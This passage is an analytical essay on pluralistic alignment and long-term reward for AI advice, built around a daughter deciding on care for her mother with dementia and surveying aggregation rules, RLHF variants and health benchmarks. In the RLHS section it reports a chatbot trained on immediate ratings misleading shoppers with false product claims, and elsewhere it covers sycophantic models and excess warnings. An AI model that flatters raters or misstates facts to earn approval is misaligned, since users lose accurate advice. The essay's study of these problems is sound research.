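A steerable model would help the exhausted carer more. If she says that safety matters most to her family, it can recommend the move and explain how to choose a residence. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method. A language model scores each candidate answer on several values, and the method picks the answer whose scores are closest to the user's stated profile. The closest answer is not always the best, however. If the carer's target is 0.7 for both safety and her mother's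 wishes, the method picks an answer that scores 0.6 on both over one that scores 1.0 on both.

Adapting an answer to the user's values can also reinforce a harmful wish. Suppose the daughter, who puts safety first, wants to lock her mother's bedroom door at night. That would stop her mother wandering, but it would also trap her if there were a fire. Sorensen and colleagues accept that someone has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt. A model may also adapt to a stereotype instead of the person. If it is told that a family is devout, it may change its advice in a way that few devout families would recognise. Wu and Bodhwani therefore insist on checking adapted answers against what people in the group think.

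Distributional pluralism has the clearest drawback. A policy that matched the raters' first choices would randomly recommend the move (A) to 60% of families and staying to 40%. If the families' preferences split the same way as the raters', 48% of families would get the answer they like least. The average benefit would be 0.52, which is lower than if every family got A (0.60) and far lower than if every family got C (0.90). A model can also match the overall split perfectly while getting every group wrong. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group prefer an option. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall 50% right.

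Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional models mainly for simulating opinion, such as when piloting a survey, and say that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. They also found that training for helpfulness and safety usually moved models further from the public's spread of answers. On a scale where 0 means identical, one model's distance from Americans' survey answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53. That matters to a researcher who wants to simulate Americans, but a patient has little reason to want advice drawn in proportion to public opinion. A model could still use the proportions to inform the daughter, by telling her that about six in ten people in her position choose residential care, although this might push her towards the majority.

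A model can pursue the first two aims in the same conversation. When it knows little, it can briefly set out the options, ask one question, and then adapt to the reply. This requires one extra message from the daughter, and it doesn't settle which perspectives the model should refuse to adopt.

### Combining scores for different values

Developers who score each value separately usually multiply the scores by weights and add them up. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues note in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that this method is simple because it turns the problem into ordinary training on one reward, but it may fail to capture the behaviour people intended.

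Suppose A scores 0.9 for safety and 0.1 for respecting the mother's wishes, B scores 0.1 and 0.9, and C, which leaves the decision open, scores 0.45 on both. With equal weights, A and B each get 0.50 and C gets 0.45. Any other weights raise either A or B, so C never gets the highest weighted sum. A developer who wants an answer that neglects neither value needs a non-linear rule, such as multiplying the scores. A and B then get 0.09 each, and C gets 0.20.

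The developer also has to apply that rule to each reply separately. A policy that gave A half the time and B half the time would average 0.5 on both values. The product of those averages is 0.25, which is higher than C's score, even though every family would get a lopsided answer.

### Combining scores for different people

The scores can also belong to people instead of values. Sorensen and colleagues give a family of rules for this case:

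W = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here u is each person's benefit from an answer, and α ≥ 0 sets how strongly the rule favours people who benefit less. At α = 0, W is the average benefit. At α = 1, W is the formula's limit, which is the geometric mean of the benefits (Nash welfare). As α grows without bound, W approaches the benefit of the worst-off person.

C gives everyone 0.9, so its W is 0.9 at every α. A's W is 0.6 at α = 0 and lower at every other α, and B's starts at 0.4. Averaging benefits and protecting the worst-off group therefore both select C, as does every rule in between.

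This agreement depends on the size of the benefits. If a second choice were worth 0.5, A would have the higher average, and C would win only if α were above about 0.26. If it were worth 0.1, α would have to be above about 0.78. Choosing C would then take 0.9 from each person in the majority to give 0.1 to each person in the minority, which is hard to defend.

A developer cannot tell from ordinary comparisons which of these cases applies, because the votes are the same in all of them. Each rule therefore needs extra information.

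| Rule | Choice in the example | Information needed beyond who preferred what |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | A | None |
| Average benefit | C | How much each person gains from one answer over another, in the same units for everyone |
| Nash welfare | C | Each person's zero point and the ratios between that person's benefits |
| Worst-off group | C | Who belongs to which group, and each group's benefit on a shared scale with a shared zero |

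The shared zero matters because comparisons do not fix a reward model's zero point. If a developer fitted one reward model to each camp and the minority's scores all came out ten points higher, the minority would never look worst off, and the rule would select A. Choosing by the average would give the same answer as before, since every answer's average would rise by the same amount. But the average is sensitive to units, and multiplying the minority's scores by 20 would give B the highest average. Vamplew and colleagues report that Nash welfare has the advantage that rescaling one person's benefits does not change the outcome.

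Developers can ask people for this information, for example by having them rate each answer or say how much they would pay for the better one, but no question makes different people's replies fully comparable. One rater's 8 out of 10 may be another's 6, and £50 means more to a poor family than to a rich one.

### Training for the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) turn the worst-off rule into a training method. They start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. They refit each model to the raters assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. During training, they repeatedly identify the group the policy serves worst and adjust the policy towards that group's reward.

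They also prove that a policy trained on one shared reward must fall short for a group with distinctive preferences, and that the guaranteed shortfall grows as the group's share of the population shrinks. In their experiments, which fit this result, GPT-4 played users with two different sets of preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

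The policies trained with the worst-off rule did better for the minority. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the starting model's, judging by the smaller group's preferences. On three datasets, these policies won 60%, 56% and 56% of the time, while policies trained on a single reward with a ten-to-one majority won 45%, 46% and 45%. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the separate rewards from equal numbers of users in each group, so a fairer comparison is with policies trained on a single reward from equal groups, which won 52%, 54% and 53%. With only 50 test prompts, differences of this size could be chance. The simulated groups were also much easier to tell apart than real people are. On PRISM, accounting for people's individual tastes barely improved predictions.

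*MPO* (2025) also describes the method as unstable to train, because it balances competing objectives, and expensive, because it needs several reward models.

The objective also uses each group's average reward over everything the policy produces, so it can favour choosing between answers at random. If a second choice were worth only 0.1, a policy that gave A half the time and B half the time would earn each group an average of 0.5, while always giving C would earn each only 0.1. The groups would do equally well, but whether a particular family got good advice would again depend on chance.

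More seriously, the worst-off rule gives the most influence to whoever is hardest to please. Suppose 2% of raters value only the reply that promises a cure from a supplement, and the method gives them their own reward model. They get nothing from A, B or C, so they are always among the worst off, and training pushes the policy towards promising that cure. So someone has to exclude illegitimate answers before applying the rule.

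### A jury of reward models

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, replaces the calculation with a vote. Each juror is a personal reward model with its own weights on shared reward functions. A language model first writes a varied set of candidate answers. Every juror then ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user receives. Because the votes are explicit, anyone with access can check how each juror ranked the answers.

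Besides the Borda count, Freedman tries three other voting rules. Plurality picks the answer with the most first-place votes. Copeland's method picks the answer with the most head-to-head wins. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first-place votes. Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting because adding a near-copy of a candidate does not change the result, and language models produce many near-copies. Under that rule, the long-winded Answer D from an earlier example could not have changed the winner.

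However, all four rules elect A in the running example because jurors submit only rankings. A jury makes the decision easier to inspect, but it does not show how strong people's preferences are. C also cannot win any vote if the language model never wrote it.

Freedman tested the voting with simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, who answered questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. For each jury, Freedman made 200 random draws of 30 jurors and recorded the most frequent winner. The four rules agreed in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when the jury mixed centuries. Freedman had specified the jurors' values by hand, so the results are not evidence about real people, but they illustrate why the voting rule is likely to matter most when the jurors differ most.

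### Approval from every side

Another option is to ask people whether an answer treats their view fairly instead of whether they like it best. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes this approach for controversial topics and calls it "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on every side. To find such an answer, a developer surveys each side and picks the answer with the highest equal approval across all sides.

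If 95% of people who favour moving approve of Answer A but only 15% of those who favour staying do, and 80% of each side approve of Answer C, the test selects C. It requires only a yes or no from each person and a record of which side they are on, so nobody has to measure benefit on a shared scale.

Stray rejects a simpler test, that a neutral model should never change anyone's mind, because such a model would have to hide good arguments or even lie. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that complete neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, though developers can approximate it. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 208,152 evaluations of AI responses from 7,434 people to test a definition of neutrality based on approval.

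The approach suits public disputes such as assisted dying better than a family's decision. An answer can represent every view fairly and still be useless to someone who has to act tonight. Each side's view also has to merit inclusion. If believers in the supplement counted as one side, a model could win their approval only by presenting the cure as a serious possibility. Stray describes the method as a democratic default for cases where nobody has more specific knowledge, but such knowledge often exists in medicine.

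### Tests on health questions

In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested the three aims on health. They used a language model to select items about health from existing surveys, polls and collections of moral dilemmas. This gave them 13,601 short situations, such as "Abstain from vaccination", and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. People checked a tenth of the items and agreed that 80% of these concerned health.

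For the Overton aim, Shetty and colleagues used 1,649 situations, each with a list of relevant values. For vaccination, these include health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. They used another model to count how many of the values each answer expressed. They compared plain models, models told to be pluralistic, and Modular Pluralism, an earlier method in which a main model summarises comments from six smaller models trained on different communities' texts.

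Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) replaced the six fixed models with six personas invented for each situation in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*. Each persona has a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role. One example is a steward of public health who wants to reduce harm across the population. A model writes a comment from each persona's standpoint, and the main model combines the comments. The table gives the share of listed values that the answers covered. The two papers report identical figures for the plain models and for Modular Pluralism, so we can compare all four methods.

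| Model | Plain | Told to be pluralistic | Modular Pluralism | Six personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8% | 22.9% | 15.4% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6% | 40.6% | 22.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4% | 34.4% | 22.3% | 44.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9% | 27.4% | 24.5% | 25.4% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4% | 33.0% | 14.8% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3% | 29.4% | 25.1% | 42.7% |
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 21.1% |

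The personas beat the plain model in five of seven cases. A simple instruction to be pluralistic beat the personas in four of the seven, but Zhong and colleagues did not make that comparison. The paper also gives two different figures for Qwen2.5-14B, 42.7% and 25.5%, in what appears to be the same setup. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single persona raised coverage to 38.0% and all six raised it to 44.3%, so about half the gain did not require more than one persona.

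Personas did better on the other two aims. When models had to answer from a stated perspective, personas gave almost every model its highest accuracy, between 58% and 67% in the cases Zhong and colleagues list. These questions have 2.3 options on average, so random guessing would be right at least 44% of the time. Personas also brought the models' answers closest to the public's distribution of answers.

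An answer can cover many values and still be bad advice. Shetty and colleagues found that longer answers tended to cover more values, partly because the checking model processed them one sentence at a time. Their sources include *Value Kaleidoscope*, whose values GPT-4 generated. The score does not penalise indefensible additions. For the situation "donating a kidney when i have only one", the answer that Shetty and colleagues consider more representative mentions the risk to the donor but adds that cultural and religious beliefs differ. Someone with one kidney needs to hear that donating it would leave them dependent on dialysis or a transplant.

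Zhong and colleagues also asked judges which of two answers better reflected pluralistic values, and the judges clearly preferred the personas' answers to those of the plain model. But the human judges were two of the paper's co-authors, and they agreed only moderately. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that inventing many distinct personas does not show how common their views are among real people. None of the models in these tests is current, and nobody asked patients or carers whether the answers had helped them.

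### Who decides that an answer is legitimate?

All of these methods assume that someone has already removed the answers that don't belong on the list. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Under the second test, recommending a supplement could count as reasonable just because the supplement is popular. They allow extra restrictions, such as for safety, but leave open who should impose them.

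An answer could instead count as legitimate if a competent, informed and well-meaning person could defend it. This test gives more weight to reasons than to how many people agree, but someone still has to judge who is competent and what counts as a defence.

Professionals are the obvious judges of medical facts. English negligence law shows how they can set a standard without agreeing on one answer. Since the Bolam case of 1957, courts have generally not found doctors negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors would have done something else. Since the Bolitho case of 1997, that opinion must also withstand logical analysis. Under such a test, a minority view can be legitimate, but wide support is not enough to make a view legitimate. The test would rule out the supplement and permit both moving and staying. But doctors have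 no special expertise in whether sleeping safely is worth more to this woman than having her own piano.

The law also determines who may decide. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make her own decisions unless there is evidence that she cannot. If she lacks that capacity, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests and consider her past and present wishes. A model should therefore not treat the daughter's preference as settling where her mother lives. But laws differ between countries, and complying with them is not enough to make advice good.

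Public deliberation suits questions that come up in thousands of conversations, such as how much a model should say about absent relatives. A panel drawn from the public, including carers and people with early dementia, could hear evidence and give reasons for its rules. But it could not examine each family's case, and its majority might dismiss a minority's way of caring.

The mother has the strongest claim to choose among legitimate answers, because it is her life. But her belief in the supplement does not make it work, and she cannot oblige her daughter to give up a job. A woman with dementia who always said she would hate residential care may also seem content after a month there. Thoughtful people disagree about whether her earlier or her present wishes should count for more, and no survey can settle that question.

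The developer decides whatever the others leave open, including the choice of raters, candidate answers and weights, and how bad an answer must be to be excluded. These decisions give the company power over the outcome, but it has no special insight into what families owe one another. That is a reason for developers to publish the principles they use and let outsiders challenge them.

These authorities conflict less if each decides a different part of the question. Professional evidence can rule out answers that rest on false claims, and the law can rule out those that violate someone's rights. The choice among the remaining answers can then depend on the values of the people who will live with the decision. Developers and public panels would still have to settle the borderline cases.

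### When the cared-for person is absent

The daughter writes the prompt, reads the answer and may click thumbs up, while her mother does none of these things. When they want different things, every method that learns from users' feedback, not only personalisation, will therefore learn the daughter's preferences rather than her mother's.

The nearest technical proposal comes from research on robots and other agents that share a space with people. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) adds a term to the agent's reward for everyone its actions affect. The agent does not need to know exactly what those people want, because the method uses a set of things they might want, each with a probability. A "caring coefficient" sets how much each person counts.

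We can apply this to the daughter's question with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 70% chance that her mother cares most about staying at home and a 30% chance that she would come to enjoy the company in a residence.

| Answer | Benefit to the daughter | Mother, if home matters most (70%) | Mother, if she would enjoy company (30%) | Mother's expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 |
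| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.82 |

If only the daughter counts, A wins. With her coefficient fixed at 1, C overtakes A once her mother's coefficient exceeds about 0.5. Alamdari and colleagues also offer a cautious version, which uses the worst possibility for the other person instead of the expected one. In that version, C overtakes A once the mother's coefficient exceeds about 0.33.

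A high coefficient for one person can be unfair to others. In an example from the paper, an agent has to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses Alice's flowers. With a coefficient of 1 for Alice, the agent walks around them. With a coefficient of 10, it builds a fence with great effort, and Bob then has to take the longer way too. A model that gave the mother's wishes overwhelming weight might likewise produce advice that a daughter close to collapse should carry on.

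Getting the mother's numbers is harder. Alamdari and colleagues worked with simple simulated worlds, where the designer can specify what everyone wants. In a chat, the model has only the daughter's account, which may be mistaken or distorted by exhaustion even if she is honest. A persona of "the patient" would provide only a guess about an average patient.

Developers can still improve the training data by asking some raters to judge each answer as the daughter and others to judge it as the mother, and keeping the two sets of scores separate. Better still, they could recruit people with early dementia, who can say how it feels to read advice about themselves. These ratings would make training account for the mother's stake in the answer, though they would not show what this particular mother wants. The model can also ask the daughter what her mother has said. If the daughter has already told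 it, the model should use what she wrote instead of asking again.

### Does pluralism permit anything?

A critic may object that once autonomy, safety, dignity and relationships all count, a clever writer can defend any advice by appealing to one of them. For example, the writer could say that locking the bedroom door promotes safety, or that the supplement offers hope.

The supplement example is the easier one to answer, because pluralism concerns which things are valuable and does not loosen the standards for factual claims. A false promise gives the daughter hope only until her mother gets worse, and the family may spend money and time on the supplement that they needed for something else.

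The locked door is a harder case, because it would prevent some accidents. A pluralist can reject an answer without choosing weights if another answer is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. But this test rejects fewer answers as the list of values grows. If two answers differ at random on two independent values, there is a 50% chance that one is better on both. With five values, the chance that one is better on all of them is only about 6%, so the critic would be nearly right if this were the only test.

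Pluralists also need minimum standards, because an answer can fail by doing too badly on one value, however well it does on the others. Locking a confused woman in a room that she could not escape in a fire falls below any reasonable minimum for her safety and freedom, and a good score for preventing wandering does not make up for it. A weighted sum has no such minimums, so developers would have to check them separately.

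Minimum standards still leave room for more than one legitimate answer, because people can agree that the door must stay unlocked and still disagree about whether the mother should move. The main danger is setting the minimum too high. A family may knowingly accept a greater risk of falls so that a dying woman can stay in her own bed, and a strict safety rule would stop a model from helping them do it well.

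## Rewarding effects that appear after the conversation

After a developer has decided which answers are legitimate, early ratings may still favour the most convenient one. To correct this, developers can show raters simulated consequences, wait for real ones, or ask professionals who have seen many similar cases. They can also let users ask for a model that gives more weight to later consequences.

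### Judging advice with hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried the first approach. RLHS stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, and it adds a step to ordinary RLHF:

1. A simulated user talks to a chatbot and decides what to do.
2. A world model, which is a language model that predicts events, simulates what follows from the decision.
3. A simulated rater sees the outcomes of two conversations and chooses the better conversation.
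4. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices, either through a reward model or directly.

In the main experiment, the chatbot advised people shopping for products such as televisions. It could see the price and eight features of three products. The user could not see the features but had a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues scored each decision by its "true utility". Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying £1,000 when £800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

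A small model trained on immediate ratings received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its users' average utility was −0.71. In one conversation, it claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Training with hindsight instead lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18.

The team then tested two similarly trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants shopped for a product that met a requirement the researchers had given them, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

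| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, although one chatbot was much worse. The experiment provides the direct comparison that the studies of flattery and disempowerment lacked. It is good evidence that training on early ratings can teach a model to mislead people, although the ratings used in training came from language models.

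### Why the world model must not read the conversation

A rater who doesn't know the outcome has to predict it, and the chatbot's answer can influence that prediction. The chatbot can therefore earn a higher score either by giving better advice or by making the rater too optimistic. In RLHS, the world model doesn't receive the conversation as input, so the chatbot can affect the simulated outcome only through what the user decides to do. Describing a television too favorably, for example, can't improve its simulated picture quality.

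Liang and colleagues argue that this works even when the world model makes mistakes, because the chatbot still gains nothing by distorting the facts. When they replaced the large world model with the small chatbot's own model, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. Suppose each month counts γ times as much as the month before, where γ is between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues show that a simulation that looks N months ahead can misstate the difference in value between two policies by at most

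γ^(N+1) × (best monthly reward − worst monthly reward) / (1 − γ)

The simulation might miss up to γ^(N+1) of the largest difference that any two policies could have. If γ is 0.9, looking six months ahead could miss up to 48% of that difference, and looking two years ahead up to 7%. But someone who cares about the mother's later months nearly as much as the next one might have a γ of 0.99, and then looking two years ahead could still miss up to 78%.

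### From televisions to a mother's care

Whether a television has 8K resolution is a fixed fact, but to simulate the daughter's decision, a world model would have to predict how one woman with dementia will sleep, eat and get along with strangers.

Rough predictions might still be useful. Under the invented scores, a rater chose the ready-made message to the brother over Answer C (which explains the trade-off and asks what the mother wants) only if they foresaw less than a third of the difference in later effects. A simulation that showed them half of that difference would lead them to choose C. But a world model might also be wrong in the same direction every time, for example by always predicting that new residents settle in happily. Keeping the model away from the conversation prevents manipulation but does not correct this bias, and training would pass it on to the answers every family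 gets.

Chance can mislead raters too. Suppose that of every ten women like the mother who stayed at home, nine would do well and one would break a hip. A rater who saw only the broken hip might mark down good advice. Showing raters several outcomes in realistic proportions would help, but would take them longer. Even then, two raters could both see that the mother was happier at home and fell twice, and still disagree about whether staying was right.

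In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also simulate effects on people outside the conversation. A language model lists events that could follow from an answer, then events that could follow from those, and labels each by likelihood, timing and severity. It identifies groups the most important events would affect and writes feedback from their point of view. The original model uses this feedback to revise its answer, and the developers can then train it to prefer the revision.

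When GPT-4o-mini carried out the whole method, its revised answers beat the best of several ordinary answers 99%, 62% and 52% of the time on three safety benchmarks, and lost 0%, 18% and 39% of the time. In the daughter's case, the method could draw attention to her mother and brother, whom flattering replies tend to leave out. But a model would be imagining their reactions, and because the method aims to minimise risk, the model might also learn to add too many warnings.

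### Learning from real outcomes

Real outcomes avoid the errors of a simulator, and developers do not always have to wait for them. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training a model to make forecasts about past events. The developers hide all information from after the forecast date, then reward the model according to what happened. Unlike an AI judge's reassessment of the information the model already had, the outcome adds new evidence.

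A developer could do something similar with old conversations if it knew what had happened to the people in them. But advice can change what happens, while a forecast usually doesn't. The records would show how the mother fared after the advice her daughter received, but not how she would have fared after different advice.

Users' later actions are another source of evidence. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes learning from purchases, returns, edits and cancellations, because people may politely thank a model for useless advice but are unlikely to buy something out of politeness. These actions are still ambiguous, since the daughter might cancel a place in a residence because the advice was bad or because her mother has died.

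Advertisers have worked on delayed outcomes for years, and *DMRL* (2026) outlines two approaches from that field. One corrects for people who haven't acted yet, since someone who buys nothing today may buy next week. The other predicts long-term results from early signs. In care, a friendly reply from the brother might predict that the family will cope better six months later. But once a developer rewards friendly replies, the model may learn to write messages that hide the bad news, and the replies will no longer predict how well the family copes.

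### Giving credit to single replies

Anderson and colleagues rank possible training signals by how hard they are to obtain. The easiest are features of a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective or helping them tolerate uncertainty. Researchers would still have to check whether these features lead to better outcomes. A reward for helping users tolerate uncertainty could favour Answer C even when the family has already decided.

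A more expensive option is to train a second model to predict how a conversation will turn out from its first part. Developers can use its predictions to reward individual replies with a technique called potential-based shaping. Suppose the predicted outcome is 0.4 at the start, 0.7 after the first reply and 0.6 after the second. The replies earn the changes, 0.3 and −0.1. When the real outcome arrives, the developer adds it and subtracts the last prediction, which gives a total of

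0.3 − 0.1 + (outcome − 0.6) = outcome − 0.4

Every conversation that starts from the same prompt has the same 0.4 subtracted, so the one with the best real outcome still gets the highest total. The predictions only help assign credit among the replies. As Anderson and colleagues point out, someone still has to specify which outcome matters.

The most expensive option is to compare whole conversations by what people say about them later, such as whether they regret what they did. This avoids having to work out how much each reply contributed to the outcome, but developers have to collect these later reports.

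### The cost of following people up

Anderson and colleagues propose asking volunteers how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation. Questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale could measure general well-being, and other questions could cover regret or progress towards the person's own goals. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and train on the answers only after checking that they measure what they should.

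Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 adults in the United States to one of four groups. Three groups discussed personal problems 12 times over three weeks with an affirming, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the fourth had no conversations. People found the affirming version more helpful and felt better after talking to it, but those who used it reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral version (averages of 5.51 and 5.70 out of 7). Ratings of single conversations would have missed this difference. It is small, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

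The study also shows how hard it is to keep people involved. Although participants were paid and could earn a bonus, 15.7% of those assigned to a chatbot did not complete all 12 sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between the groups, and their analysis assumes that whether data are missing depends only on things they recorded. That assumption would be risky in a study of carers. Suppose advice helps 600 families and harms 400, and that 80% of the families it helped answer a follow-up survey but only 30% of those it harmed do. The developer would hear from 480 families who were helped and 120 who were harmed, and would conclude that the advice helped 80% of families instead of 60%.

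Confounding would remain even if everyone replied. Models may recommend residential care more often to families in crisis, whose outcomes would be worse whatever they did. Choosing at random which legitimate answer to recommend would solve this, and could be defended on the same grounds as trials in which doctors don't know which treatment is better. But families should know they are taking part, and many would refuse to let chance influence where their mother lives. Randomizing only how the model discusses the decision would be easier to justify.

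Such a trial would need about 390 people for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in social satisfaction. The developer might also replace the model before a six-month follow-up finishes. OpenAI, for example, had replaced GPT-5.2 by the second round of tests on the physicians' dilemmas.

Follow-ups also raise a privacy problem. Anderson and colleagues want them to be voluntary and to collect as little as possible, but in the daughter's case the most useful facts concern her mother's health, and her mother has not agreed to share them. A developer could ask the daughter only about her own regret, but would then learn even less about the person who had to move.

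### Rubrics written by physicians

Physicians have often seen how advice like this turns out, so their rubrics can help an immediate score reflect some of an answer's likely later effects. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test models on health questions. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the benchmark has 5,000 conversations and involved 262 physicians from 60 countries. The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all according to TechRound. Each criterion adds up to 10 points for good advice or subtracts points for bad advice. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the points earned divided by the most an answer could earn, with a minimum of 0.

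A rubric for the daughter's question might give 7 points for discussing safety at night, 8 for considering what the mother wants and 5 for considering the daughter's own health. It might deduct 10 for promising that a supplement will restore memory. An answer that covered the first two topics would score 15/20, or 0.75. If it also made the promise about the supplement, it would score 0.25.

HealthBench tests trained models, but developers can use the same kind of rubric as a reward, which makes the choice of weights more important. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because people wrote and weighted its criteria without clearly explaining why one matters more than another. It instead generates criteria automatically from medical guidelines. This could make medical claims easier to check, but guidelines can't determine how many points a woman's attachment to her home is worth.

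### How far the physicians agreed

To check the automatic grader, OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met certain criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. At least two physicians judged each answer against the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians considered the criterion met 77% of the time, and pairs of random judgements at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict.

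Physicians rarely disagreed because some were stricter than others in general. Differences between individuals explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Missing information mattered more. Other physicians had labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty, and the rates of disagreement differed sharply:

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
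|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty that more information would not resolve | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

High agreement on a rubric does not mean that there is only one good answer. HealthBench tested whether answers met given criteria. In the physicians' dilemmas, doctors had to decide what to do, and they split sharply even with the same information. Two doctors can agree that an answer explains the uncertainty and still recommend different treatments.

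Physicians disagreed most on the group of criteria about seeking more context, in 30.0% of cases. This matters for Answer C because its value depends partly on whether a question is worth asking. These figures cover only 34 criteria that recur across conversations, and the labels in the table explain only about 3% of the disagreement.

### Can a checklist accept opposite answers?

A fixed checklist can accept both moving and staying if it scores how an answer reaches its recommendation. Nothing in the daughter's example rubric depends on where her mother ends up living, so Answer A (moving) and Answer B (staying at home with paid help) could both earn all 20 points. If the two answers score equally, training also leaves their relative frequency the same as in the starting model.

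Suppose a physician adds an item worth 7 points for recommending residential care. Answer B can then earn at most 20 of the 27 points, or 0.74. If the penalty strength β is 0.1, as in the earlier examples, training would multiply the odds in favour of A by about 13, so one opinionated item can nearly eliminate a legitimate answer.

Even a neutral rubric may reward an answer for covering everything. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded the answers. On average, the answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. Eleven language models met between 40% and 52% across the benchmark. GPT-5.1 graded the models, so their scores are not directly comparable with the physicians', but the physicians' low scores suggest that a doctor can give a reasonable answer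 without meeting most of the criteria.

Zheng and colleagues responded by setting a threshold at the physicians' average. An answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria gets no credit, and credit rises gradually from there. Two answers could both reach the threshold without meeting any of the same criteria, so they could make opposite recommendations. But an answer that meets exactly 10 criteria gets only 1/21 of the available credit, so training on this score would still favour long answers. The criteria also have equal weight and no penalties for dangerous advice, which Zheng and colleagues leave to future work.

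In April 2026, OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which uses conversations between clinicians and models. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), at least three physicians assessed every example in a three-stage review. More reviewers should catch items that reflect one doctor's habits. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and access to the web. The result is impressive, but clinicians ask different questions from a daughter deciding where her mother will live, and rubrics don't measure what happens to the patient after the conversation.

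### Concierge, collaborator or coach

Anderson and colleagues would let users decide how much a model should consider the long term. They propose that companies offer at least one widely available mode optimised and evaluated for long-term well-being. Users would have to opt in, and could choose among three roles: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with them, and a coach that challenges them.

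If asked to write to the brother, the concierge would write the message. The collaborator might first ask what the daughter wants him to understand, and the coach might ask why the brother is only now hearing about the decision. When the model disagrees, it should briefly explain why, referring to the user's goals or the evidence. The user can overrule it or switch roles at any time. Anderson and colleagues also want companies to publish what each mode is optimised for and to repeat their tests after every major update.

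The proposal goes beyond offering a choice of tones. Anderson and colleagues argue that if developers train a model to please, instructions alone will keep working against that training. Ibrahim and colleagues encountered this problem when they built their neutral chatbot. It still flattered users without any instruction to agree with them, so they used a second step to remove the flattery from its replies.

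### The charge of paternalism

One objection to a well-being mode is that it is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people's choices for their own good. A company would decide what is good for its users and have a machine push them towards it. Anderson and colleagues reply that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any challenge and can override it. Similarly, a strict trainer is not being paternalistic when they tell a client who hired them to keep going.

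This reply works well for the coach's individual challenges but less well for the design of the mode, because someone still has to decide what counts as well-being. A mode trained to improve life satisfaction might advise a daughter to do less for her mother, although the daughter would rather be tired than feel she had abandoned her. Measuring progress towards goals she has stated herself would respect her more. Anderson and colleagues also concede that defaults and labels can steer people even when the choice is formally free, so they want outsiders to be able to audit defaults and labels too.

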